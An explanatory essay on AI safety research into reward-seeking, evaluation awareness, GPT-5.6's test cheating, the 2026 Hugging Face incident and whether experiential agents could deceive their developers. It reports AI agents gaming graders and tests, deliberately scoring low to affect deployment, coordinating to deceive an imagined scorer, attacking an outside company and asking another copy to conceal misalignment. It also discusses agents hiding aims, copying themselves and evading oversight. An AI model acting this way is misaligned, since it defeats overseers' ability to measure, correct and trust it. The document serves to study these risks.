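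To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. Its gap on comprehensions was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward hacker, built on Kimi K2.5, shifted much less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned reward hacking less thoroughly. The method therefore detects differences between models, although the unmodified model's 33-point gap shows that some deference to graders is common.

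The study doesn't establish why a model seeks its grader's approval. The model may value approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval to keep training from changing some other goal. The study's definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both motives, though only the second could amount to scheming.

A reward hack does not always reveal a goal. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may have learned a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without regard for how it is scored. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that reward hacking is a structural result of having capable models optimise imperfect measures, not a by-product of particular training choices. It is therefore risky to infer from a hack alone that reinforcement learning has given a model a new goal.

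### Awareness of evaluation during o3's training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined o3's written reasoning during training for ability, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent over this training, which included no alignment scenarios that could have taught this directly. In ability tests, the share remained at zero.

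They also tracked "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about scoring or oversight from outside the story of the task. It increased in tests of both alignment and ability. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one scenario metagaming became steadily more common while reasoning length stayed about the same.

These figures measure situational awareness, or at least the tendency to write about it, which is different from having a goal. In a scenario about falsifying a survey, the model came to reason more about oversight and reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no case in which the model took on a villainous persona. They also ran some of the tests from Anthropic's 2025 study of misalignment caused by reward hacking in production training, and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning.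 But successful reward hacking had stayed very rare in o3's training, so its run may have lacked the condition Anthropic was studying.

One experiment connects evaluation awareness to incentives. The researchers gave the model a set of questions and told it that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, a score below the threshold would block it. During training, the model reasoned increasingly about being evaluated, but only in the version where a high score would block deployment. Unless the versions differed in some other way, the model was recognizing when information about the evaluation mattered for its choice.

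Safety training had mixed effects on this reasoning:

| Scenario | Metagaming before → after | Misaligned actions before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid penalties | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Reporting on an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Answering questions when a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The improvement on the log could mean that the model had learned either to be honest or to stop writing down its calculations. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on ways to distinguish the two. Such reasoning was rare in ordinary use. They confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and 0.03 per cent of the assistant's turns in a sample from ChatGPT.

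### A time horizon that depends on how one counts cheating

By June 2026 a released model, GPT-5.6, was breaking the rules of its tests often enough to spoil the results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. To do this, METR gives the model more than a hundred coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

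When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
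| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. On many tasks, the model got a result that would normally earn a pass by a method the task ruled out, as one would expect if it had learned to aim at the score. But METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. A model that treats "complete this task" as its overriding instruction might cheat just as much without having high scores as a general goal.

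METR found the openness of the cheating reassuring. It argued that if OpenAI's monitoring caught this behaviour, it would probably also have caught systematic power-seeking or a model that only pretended to be aligned. This argument is weaker for a model that hides its aims better than it hides its cheating. METR says it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI had reported to METR already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

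### What moved the agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examine about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI called highly persistent, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

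The instructions told each agent to solve its exercise by one specified route. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this route can't work for 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises, and most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had such exercises. They soon worked out the expected answers by other means. But they believed that a scorer would read their records and reject any answer they hadn't reached in the intended way, so they began a large joint effort to deceive the scorer.

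No such check existed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had. They put great effort into satisfying an imagined grader, so their beliefs about the scoring must have guided their actions more than the actual scoring did.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. METR had AI tools classify the reasons (sometimes several per agent) that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven were looking for information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 for solutions or records of other runs. Sixty-six had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details, 25 were following another agent's assignment, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about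 60 per cent of the agents. METR had no time to check the classifications carefully. The tools also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and METR couldn't rule out that the analysis was misleading.

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent refused to take part. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

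The agents worked hard to fool the automated scorer, and they often looked for ways around automatic security checks. METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to hide from people.

Some agents also tried experiments that could end their own run or ruin their exercise, so that others could learn from the outcome. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It had already seen an answer it wasn't supposed to have and expected the scorer to fail it whatever it did, so it seemed to have little to lose. But an agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to make the sacrifice.

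### Three explanations and how to test them

The same behaviour could come from a goal that training had built into the model, from excessive zeal about the assigned task, or from playing a part. Each explanation predicts something different if researchers change the situation:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Pursuit of a trained-in goal, such as a high score | The behaviour survives changes of task, prompt and story, but shifts when the model's beliefs about reward change |
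| Over-eager completion of the task | The behaviour stops when the instructions accept "this is impossible" as a full answer |
| Role play | The behaviour changes with the story even when the incentives stay the same |

The evidence favours the view that the late o3 checkpoints acquired a goal in training. When Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs about the grader, its behaviour changed to match, on tasks as different as coding style and honesty. This happened even where the user wanted the opposite, so over-eagerness to serve the user can't explain it.

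Excessive zeal explains the beginning of the Hugging Face incident well. The agents had exercises they couldn't complete, budgets that sometimes lasted for days, and a strong push to succeed. Zeal explains less well why agents took risks for other agents' exercises. But they may have treated messages from their peers as further instructions, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

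Role play could also have contributed. For an agent that came across hundreds of others, already organised into teams with coordinators and their own jargon, joining in was the obvious way to continue the story. The agents' persistence over several days does not rule out role play, because a character can be as inventive as the model that plays it.

Researchers could separate these explanations by rerunning the exercises with one change at a time. They could tell some agents that reporting an impossible exercise earns full marks, and place others among peers that refuse to cheat. For a third group, they could keep the incentives but remove any sign of a collective. Testing the main model this way would be difficult, since OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted that model and restricted researchers' access to it. Some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also joined the attack, and that model is still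 available.

Even a clear result wouldn't show that reinforcement learning was responsible. According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigations into whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs that reinforced it. Its work on the Hugging Face incident didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The o3 study followed a model through its training, so it is better evidence about the effect of reward, even though the behaviour it measured was far less dramatic.

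### Does any of these goals outlast its episode?

A model that breaks rules to finish a task is pursuing a goal, but it is scheming in Carlsmith's sense only if it behaves well now in order to gain power later. The Hugging Face agents did almost the opposite when they attacked an outside company to earn marks on an exercise. A schemer would avoid such an attack because it invites scrutiny.

Some of o3's reasoning was explicitly limited to the current episode. In the survey scenario, it considered how to get the best final reward and wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation". A model that cares only about its current grade can still lie to its grader, but it has no reason to accept a lower grade now for an advantage in a later episode.

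The Hugging Face agents came closer to having a lasting goal, because some of them helped others to succeed after their own runs had ended. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same exercise and a much larger budget, and the newcomer later directed much of the cheating effort. The effort could outlast each agent because later agents read its plans in the messages. If someone had deleted the messages, a new agent would have started with only its exercise and the habits in its weights.

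It is also unclear where an episode, in Carlsmith's sense, ended for these agents. If OpenAI rewarded agents in training for the success of a whole team, helping a teammate after an agent's own run had ended would fall within the episode. METR published nothing on how the internal model was rewarded, because OpenAI had part of that account removed to protect its intellectual property.

The best candidate for a goal beyond the episode is o3's behaviour on questions where a high score would block deployment. Nobody had given the model a goal in that scenario. After safety training, it still took misaligned actions in 10.8 per cent of samples, and the only purpose of a deliberately low score would have been to affect what happened to the model later. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think that the consequences for its deployment or abilities were at least part of the motive, and the behaviour persisted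 across many variations of the scenario. But the model learned of those consequences from the scenario itself. It would answer this way if it had picked up a preference for being deployed, but also if it was continuing a familiar story about an AI that wants to survive.

Apollo Research also lists a paper about an open-weight model, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. Scheming in Carlsmith's sense includes thinking about how training will change one's later behaviour, but a model could think about this without acting on it.

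*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that most current systems respond to prompts without keeping stable goals between interactions, and that agents tend to drift from their goals over long tasks. None of these cases contradicts that. They give good evidence that some models trained on outcomes steer towards results within a task, and some evidence that they steer towards the grader's approval in particular. To show that a model has a lasting goal, researchers would have to give it many unrelated tasks with no shared notes, each letting it advance the same later outcome by accepting a lower score on the current task. A model with a lasting goal would keep favouring that outcome across the tasks.

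## Does strategic deception require a world model learned from experience?

Even with a goal, a model can plan a deception only if it can predict what the deception would achieve. Sutton doubts that language models can make such predictions, because they learn from what people wrote and not from what happens after they act. If he is right, language models would be bad at strategic deception even after reinforcement learning had given them goals. An experiential agent would learn what its actions lead to in the course of its normal work.

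### What a seller must know to hide a fault

Strategic deception means causing a false belief in someone because the belief serves the deceiver's goal. Suppose a woman is selling a car whose gearbox has a fault that makes it slip when cold. The car would be worth $6,000 without the fault but is worth $3,000 with it. The buyer thinks the car is 80 per cent likely to be sound, and he wants a test drive. The fault shows nine times out of ten when the gearbox is cold, so the seller warms it up by driving the car for half an hour before he arrives.

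To think of this trick, she has to know what the buyer believes, including that the car has been standing all morning. She also has to predict how a smooth drive will change his mind. A sound car always drives smoothly, while a cold faulty one does so one time in ten. A buyer who assumes that the gearbox is cold should therefore conclude

P(sound | smooth) = (0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.976

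and value the car at about $5,930. If he noticed the fault, he would offer $3,000.

The seller must also know whether anyone is watching. If the buyer comes early or touches the warm bonnet, he learns much less about the car from the smooth drive, and he learns something about her from the warmth. Finally, she has to consider whether the buyer will find out later and make a claim. If a claim would cost her $4,000, the trick pays only if the chance of one is below about 73 per cent.

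The seller needs to know very little physics to deceive the buyer. She needs one fact about the gearbox, and it doesn't matter whether she learned it by driving the car or from a mechanic. She may never have sold a car before. Most of what she needs to know is about the buyer and her own position.

### Predicting what people say and predicting what happens

In the interview, Patel argued that a system must build a model of the world to imitate the trillions of tokens of text on the internet. Sutton replied that language models only mimic people, who do have a model of the world. He said language models can predict what a person would say, but "they don't have the ability to predict what will happen."

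For a deceiver, predicting what people will say overlaps with predicting what will happen. When a fraudster writes to a victim, the next event is the victim's reply, so a model that can predict the reply can predict the event. Silver and Sutton include the user's future replies among the things an agent's world model should predict. Even if Sutton's claim is true, language models may have much of the knowledge needed for deception.

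His claim is stronger where the effect of a statement depends on who makes it. Most sellers who write "no faults" are telling the truth, and their buyers are content. A model that has learned this pattern may also predict a contented buyer for a seller who is lying. The seller in the example needs to know what would happen if she said it about this car. An agent that acts and observes the results can correct this mistake, whereas a model that learns only from text has to rely on accounts of lies that failed, such as court reports.

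Part of the disagreement comes from the term "world model." *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that researchers apply it to things as different as video generators, learned simulators and models of how an environment changes. For deception, it helps to distinguish knowing the present state of something, such as where the pieces stand on a board, from predicting how an action will change it.

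### What Othello-GPT learned from lists of moves

The best-known evidence that prediction can teach a network about a hidden state comes from the board game Othello, in which players place discs and turn over any opposing discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games. The model saw only lists of moves and was not told the rules or that there was a board. Its top choice was illegal 93 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent after. When the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent, so the model had not simply memorised games.

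Li and colleagues then trained a second small network, known as a probe, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. At the best layer, the probe misread 1.7 per cent of the squares, compared with about a quarter for the same kind of probe on an untrained model. They also altered the internal activity so that the probe read a different disc on one square. The model's predictions then matched the legal moves on the altered board with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

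This is an early result from a toy model, but it contradicts the idea that a system trained on sequences can learn only which symbols tend to follow which. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) likewise treats training on Othello games as evidence that language models can learn a system's rules and structure. However, the moves of an Othello game fully determine the board, while the condition of a particular gearbox can't be worked out from text about cars, however much of it a model has read.

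### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of gravity

A network can contain information about a state without using it to learn something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by training the type of network used for language models on orbits from ten million simulated solar systems, until its predictions were almost perfect. If the network had discovered Newtonian mechanics, it should have easily learned to predict the force on a planet, which depends only on the masses and the distance.

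The researchers trained the model further on examples of the true forces, but its predictions remained poor. The formula that best described those predictions made no physical sense, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from the same examples, so they contained enough information to find the law.

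In Othello, Vafa and colleagues found that networks tended to treat different boards as alike if the same next moves were legal on both. A network needs no finer distinction between boards to predict legal moves. But in a separate test, a network trained on Othello games correctly identified which colour had more discs 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from scratch. The results of the two Othello studies are compatible because prediction gave the networks useful information about the board, but not a full model that they applied to every new task.

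Vafa and colleagues also gave three commercial language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the path of a planet and ten of its 450 force values, without saying what the values represented. Most of their predictions for the other 440 were poor. All three had certainly read about Newton's law, so they seem to have failed to recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and developers have since released much stronger models.

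A deceiver with the same weakness would do well in familiar cases but badly in unusual ones. For example, a seller who has read that a car should be warmed up before a test drive, but doesn't know why, would warm up even a car whose fault appears only when it is hot.

### Why an agent with many goals must contain a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good enough at many multi-step goals must contain a world model, even if nobody tried to give it one. The paper defines a world model as a table of probabilities for what each action leads to in each state. The goals are chains of sub-goals, such as reaching a room and then finding an engineer, or choices between such chains. The depth, n, is the length of the longest chain. A second number, δ, is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate can fall short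 of the best possible rate. If the best agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent succeeds at least 72 per cent of the time.

The proof uses the agent's choices as measurements. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70 per cent of the time. An experimenter tells the robot that it can succeed either by pressing a left button and having the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or by pressing a right button and having it open more than k times. If k is 6, the robot should press the right button, because the chance of more than six openings is 65 per cent. If k is 7, it should press the left one, because the chance of at most seven is 62 per cent. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten without looking inside the robot.

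Repeating this for every action and every possible result yields an estimate P̂ of each true probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the door, a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.1 guarantee an estimate within seven percentage points of the true probability. A much worse agent, with a δ of 0.9, would need to handle goals of depth 901 for the same guarantee. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered fairly accurate probabilities as long as the agents did well on average.

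The theorem assumes a finite environment in which every state is reachable from every other and the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions, provided δ is below 0.5. That makes the result more relevant to deception, since nobody can see what another person believes.

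Cifuentes adds a caveat to his proof. The goals in it refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can reach one without knowing that it has. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the hidden state at all. For example, a car dealer can observe money but not beliefs. He might find by trial and error that cars sell better after he has driven them around, and never ask why. His buyers would end up with a false belief, but he would not be deceiving them strategically, because he doesn't know that the belief makes them buy. Experience can therefore teach behaviour that misleads people without teaching a model of what they think.

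The theorem doesn't require the world model to come from experience. Richens and colleagues stress that it holds however the agent was trained, so the robot could have learned about the door from a manual. They also prove that an agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action needs no world model, so the theorem doesn't cover a single lie told for an instant reward. A scheme with many steps comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, but an agent with one fixed scheme might need less knowledge than one that can pursue many goals. The theorem also assumes fixed probabilities, and people break that assumption because a buyer who has been cheated once becomes more careful.

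### How far ahead language models can predict

More recently, *From Word to World* (2025) trained language models to predict the next state of text-based environments after each action. With enough suitable training data, the models kept track of the state over long periods, and agents that used their predictions made safer decisions and learned faster. The benefits depended on how complex the environment was and on whether the training data covered the relevant kind of behaviour. Such data records the results of actions, but the actions don't have to be the model's own.

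The survey *World Models* (2026) describes WebDreamer, a system in which a language model predicts in words what each possible action on a web page would do before the system chooses one. WebDreamer did substantially better than systems that simply reacted to the page. Sutton's statement is therefore too strong, since the model's predictions about what will happen are good enough to improve decisions.

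But the survey also reports that the predictions become much less accurate the further ahead they go. If each step were right 98 per cent of the time and errors were independent, a ten-step prediction would be right 82 per cent of the time and a fifty-step prediction only 36 per cent. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) summarises the literature similarly, reporting that language models can represent game states and geographical coordinates but are "often reactive rather than truly predictive" and make mistakes in multi-step causal reasoning.

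Poor long-range prediction limits a deceiver less than it might seem. A fraudster who reads each reply before writing the next message needs to predict only a step or two ahead. Long-range prediction matters more for a plan that goes unobserved for weeks, or for a lie whose consequences come much later.

### What a deceiver can learn by reading

The seller in the example draws on knowledge of the physical world, of people and of her own situation. Text can supply part of each:

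| Knowledge | In the seller's case | What text can supply | What text usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physical world | The gearbox slips when cold | General causes and effects | The condition of this car today |
| People | Buyers assume that a parked car is cold | How people tend to reason and respond | What this buyer suspects |
| Her own situation | The buyer has not arrived yet | How sales and inspections usually work | Whether anyone is watching now |

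Text is probably most useful for learning about people, because so much of it records what they want, believe and say to each other. Such knowledge does not make a system care about anyone. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer learns what Ahmed wants and how to get it, but that alone does not make the observer want to join him. Byrnes adds that hunters and soldiers use the same kind of understanding on those they are about to kill.

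Situational awareness is an AI system's knowledge of its own situation. The text it learns from includes general facts, such as that developers test their models and that graders score the answers. That text doesn't include whether the system is being tested at this moment, so the system has to infer this from the current conversation.

Højmark and colleagues used invented documents that contained only general claims about graders, yet these changed how honestly a late checkpoint of o3 behaved. They hardly affected an early checkpoint. The documents supplied the knowledge, and the reinforcement learning between the two checkpoints apparently made the model ready to act on it.

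The evidence on whether models can recognise a particular test is less clear. As training went on, o3 wrote more often that it might be in a test, but only in alignment tests, so it seems to have detected something specific to them. This measure counts only written suspicions, so it would miss a model that recognised a test without saying so. An evaluation also has to measure false alarms. A model that suspects a test in 90 per cent of tests and in 90 per cent of ordinary conversations can't tell the two apart, so its suspicion wouldn't help it decide when to misbehave.

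### Why poker programs bluff opponents but not their developers

Game-playing programs have had far more experience of consequences than language models, and some of them bluff. Suppose there is $100 in the pot, and a player who holds either a winning or a worthless hand bets another $100. The opponent can fold or pay $100 to see the cards. If a share q of the player's bets are bluffs, paying wins $200 with probability q and loses $100 otherwise. The opponent gains nothing by choosing one response over the other when

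200q = 100(1 − q)

so q is one third. If the player bluffed less often, the opponent should always fold, and if the player bluffed more often, the opponent should always pay.

A program can arrive at this ratio by playing against itself, without representing what any human thinks. An opponent who knows the strategy correctly believes that one bet in three is a bluff, so the bluff hides the player's hand without misleading him about the odds. A bluff may give a weaker opponent a false belief, but the program can profit from that belief without representing it.

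The program can't deceive its developers because they are not part of its environment. It observes only cards and bets, its actions affect only the game, and its reward depends only on money won. Playing more hands would not teach it that anyone can switch it off. AlphaZero's environment was just as limited. As Li and colleagues note, its developers built in the structure of the board and the rules, so it could plan many moves ahead, but only within the game.

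*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) notes that Othello-GPT learned to predict valid moves chosen at random, whereas AlphaZero learned to choose moves that win. Othello-GPT had a representation of its board and AlphaZero was trained to win, but neither had any information about the people who trained it. A large language model, by contrast, has been trained on text about AI companies, safety tests and shutdowns before it takes its first action.

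Byrnes expects an experiential agent to plan around its developers as it would any other obstacle. If they would switch the agent off on discovering what it was trying to do, a competent planner would take that into account, perhaps by hiding it from them. This argument applies to agents that work among people, as Silver and Sutton propose, but not to AlphaZero.

### Whether experience is necessary or only makes deception more reliable

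People can plan their first lie without having seen one succeed. This counts against an argument that someone who agrees with Sutton might make, that strategic deception requires experience because only consequences show whether a lie works. The honesty of the late o3 checkpoint also changed because of documents about graders, not because of any encounter with the graders they described. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, the agents planned around a check that did not exist, so they can't have learned about it from its consequences.

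A defender of this position could point out that all these models had already been through reinforcement learning, and so had some experience. But that experience may have mattered because it gave them goals. The knowledge needed for deception can still come largely from text.

The evidence better supports the weaker view that experience makes deception more reliable, especially over long periods. Predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach, and rules of thumb fail in unfamiliar cases. An agent that sees the results of its actions can correct both kinds of error. It can also learn about particular people, even if nothing has been written about them.

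Suppose an agent files reports with a supervisor who checks some of them. An undetected lie gains the agent 1 point and a detected one loses it 19, so lying raises its expected score only if the supervisor checks fewer than 5 per cent of the reports. The agent knows from its reading only that supervisors usually check some. If its memory resets after 20 reports and it has seen no checks by then, it has learned little, because a supervisor who checks 5 per cent of reports would check none of those 20 about 36 per cent of the time. An agent that remembers 1,000 reports and 20 checks can estimate the rate at between about 1 and 3 per cent. It can learn this without lying, because checks on honest reports are just as informative about the rate.

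Through lifelong learning, the agent could discover more than the average rate, such as which reviewer skims long reports or what kind of error leads to a closer look. This knowledge becomes outdated when the supervisor changes, and it doesn't help against a supervisor who checks reports at random and often enough that lying is never worthwhile. A language model with fixed weights could record the same information in its notes if they lasted between sessions. Its supervisor could read those notes, but would find it much harder to discover what a lifelong learner had stored in its weights.

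## Can rewards taken from the world be kept in line with what people want?

An agent that keeps learning throughout its life could find out which of its reports a supervisor never checks. Whether it would exploit that knowledge depends on what it wants, and in the era-of-experience program, what it wants comes from its rewards. Silver and Sutton want the rewards to come from measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate, and the user to be able to adjust those rewards. They sketch one way to do this and say there may be others.

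### From a request to a reward

Suppose a user asks a health agent to improve her fitness. In the design that Silver and Sutton describe, this happens:

1. The user states her goal in ordinary words.
2. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with her and with the environment, and outputs a single number, the reward. For this goal the number might depend on her heart rate, sleep and steps. If she had asked to learn Spanish, it might be her exam results.
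3. The agent learns by trial and error to get as much of this reward as it can.
4. The user reports how satisfied she is, and her reports adjust the network, which then selects or combines the signals differently.

The design has two levels of optimisation, one inside the other:

lower level: choose the policy π to maximise the sum of rewards r(φ)

upper level: choose the network's weights φ to maximise the user's satisfaction with what π does

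Suppose the network starts by giving one point for every thousand steps and one for every hour of sleep. A day with 20,000 steps and five hours of sleep then scores 25, while one with 10,000 steps and eight hours of sleep scores 18, so the agent pushes the user towards the first. After a week she reports that she is exhausted. If the network responds by raising an hour of sleep to four points, the scores become 40 and 42, and the agent changes its advice without her having to say how many steps she should take.

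Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data can guide a large amount of learning in this way. A watch that takes a reading every minute produces 10,080 readings a week, and the user might give one rating in that time. Her rating is also grounded, because she gives it after experiencing the effects of the advice.

A footnote in the chapter offers a second reading, in which the user's feedback is the agent's one overall reward and the measured signals are an intermediate reward that the agent builds for itself. Byrnes doubts that the two designs are exactly equivalent. The difference matters for safety because an agent that aims at the feedback itself has a direct reason to influence what the user reports.

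### The safety benefits that Silver and Sutton claim

Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some risks. An agent that works alone for months towards a distant goal gives people fewer chances to step in, so it needs to be more trustworthy. An agent that has moved away from human data and human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They also mention job losses and misuse, and call for more research. But they think learning from experience also has three safety benefits.

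One possible safety benefit is that the agent can adapt. An agent that keeps learning can adjust to a pandemic or a hardware fault, whereas a fixed system may not. It could also recognise that its behaviour is causing concern or distress, and change that behaviour. But noticing distress is different from wanting to relieve it. A salesman may notice a customer's doubts and use them to improve his pitch. If visible distress lowers the agent's reward, the agent can increase its reward by relieving the user's distress or just by making it less visible. Adapting to hardware faults also carries a risk, since an agent that can work around a broken part might be able to work around an off switch.

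Another benefit is that people can correct a bad reward function gradually. Silver and Sutton use the thought experiment of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. In their design, signs of human concern would change the reward long before that happened. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone exploits them. They add that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. Silver made the same argument on DeepMind's podcast, in remarks that Byrnes quotes. He said he didn't claim to have the answers and that getting this right would take an enormous amount of research.

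The last benefit is that physical experiments such as drug trials take time, which may slow AI self-improvement. This limits software research least, because a software experiment may take seconds, and much of AI research is software. Slow results also delay the evidence that a reward was wrong. If an exercise plan damages the user's knees after ten years, her ratings in the first year won't reveal it.

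### How an agent could game its measurements

Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably take this form, but he disagrees with them about rewards. He describes the technical alignment problem as working out what code to write so that an AI tries to do what its programmers intended. He says that nobody, including himself, has a good plan for this.

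He begins with specification gaming. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. If the reward counts hours of sleep, the agent can drug the user. The agent can score well on every signal at once by forcing the user to exercise and preventing her from switching it off. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could make copies of itself to earn or steal money, then use the money to hire tutors or bribe the examiner.

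Most of these examples require an agent powerful enough to overpower people, but the underlying problem can also arise with weaker systems. An ordinary exercise app could raise its score by recommending the movements that the tracker overcounts most.

A modern chatbot would not misunderstand a request to improve someone's fitness in this way. Byrnes notes in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that this is why many researchers now treat fears of an over-literal AI as almost a joke. He thinks the fears will return with reinforcement learning agents, because programmers write reward functions in code rather than natural language. Silver and Sutton's reward network could contain a language model that interprets the request sensibly, but Byrnes answers that an agent would still game a learned judge, only in a different way. Trained networks often give strange outputs on unfamiliar inputs, as he argues in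 *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), and a strong learner will find those inputs. Developers could penalise unfamiliar behaviour, but the penalty would also block the new solutions they want from the agent.

One commenter on Byrnes's reply objected that human feedback would fix the problem in the fitness examples, since a user forced to exercise would complain. Byrnes had already answered that the agent could then gain by controlling the complaints. The commenter replied that an agent still forming its values couldn't coerce anyone without first getting negative feedback, so it would learn that coercion is bad. Byrnes compared this to claiming that AlphaZero could never discover a good queen sacrifice once it had learned that losing its queen is bad.

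The comparison shows that early lessons need not be permanent, but AlphaZero could try queen sacrifices in thousands of practice games without anyone minding, whereas a failed attempt to coerce a user would probably get the agent switched off. Byrnes's argument therefore depends on an agent that can plan the coercion in its world model and succeed the first time, which he expects future agents to be able to do.

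### When learned values depart from the reward

Even a correct reward function wouldn't determine what the agent wants. An agent of this kind uses its learned value function to estimate how good a plan is, because no reward has arrived yet. Training brings the value function close to the reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new ones, and an inventive agent will often think of new plans. Byrnes regards this as the source of goal misgeneralisation.

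His clearest example is that many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, even though the drug would be highly rewarding to the brain. Their learned values outweigh the reward. Some people with an addiction even take medication that stops the drug from being rewarding, which amounts to editing their own reward function. People are glad to have this ability, but a programmer who relied on a reward function to control an agent would not want the agent to have it.

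In the comments, Byrnes says that goal misgeneralisation usually corrects itself in an agent that never stops learning. If the agent wrongly expects a plan to be good, it tries the plan, gets a poor reward and updates its values. This supports part of Silver and Sutton's case for continual learning. Byrnes makes two exceptions. One is an irreversible action, such as the agent copying itself to outside computers or changing its reward function. The other is a situation the agent deliberately avoids, as people avoid the drug, so it never finds out what the reward would have been.

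Another exchange in the comments was about questions that the reward doesn't help answer. A commenter argued that people can't learn from any human reward whether they are right to care about conscious computer programs as well as people, so two people with the same upbringing could reach opposite conclusions. Very capable agents would face many such questions. Byrnes replied that he was focusing on violent takeover because the proposal didn't yet rule out even that. The two agreed that no reward function could reliably judge an agent's behaviour all the way up to superintelligence.

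### Why repeated correction may stop working

Developers of reinforcement learning systems already deal with bad rewards routinely. They train an agent, see what it does, and if they don't like the result, switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. In a well-known case, an agent playing a boat-racing game drove in circles because it could collect points that way without finishing the race. Developers of such an agent can add rewards for passing checkpoints along the course, or remove the objects it circles to collect.

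Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to work for quite a while. The loop depends on developers noticing the problem and on the agent letting them fix it, so it stops working once an agent can plan around its developers. Such an agent could hide its aims while it gathered resources or copied itself elsewhere.

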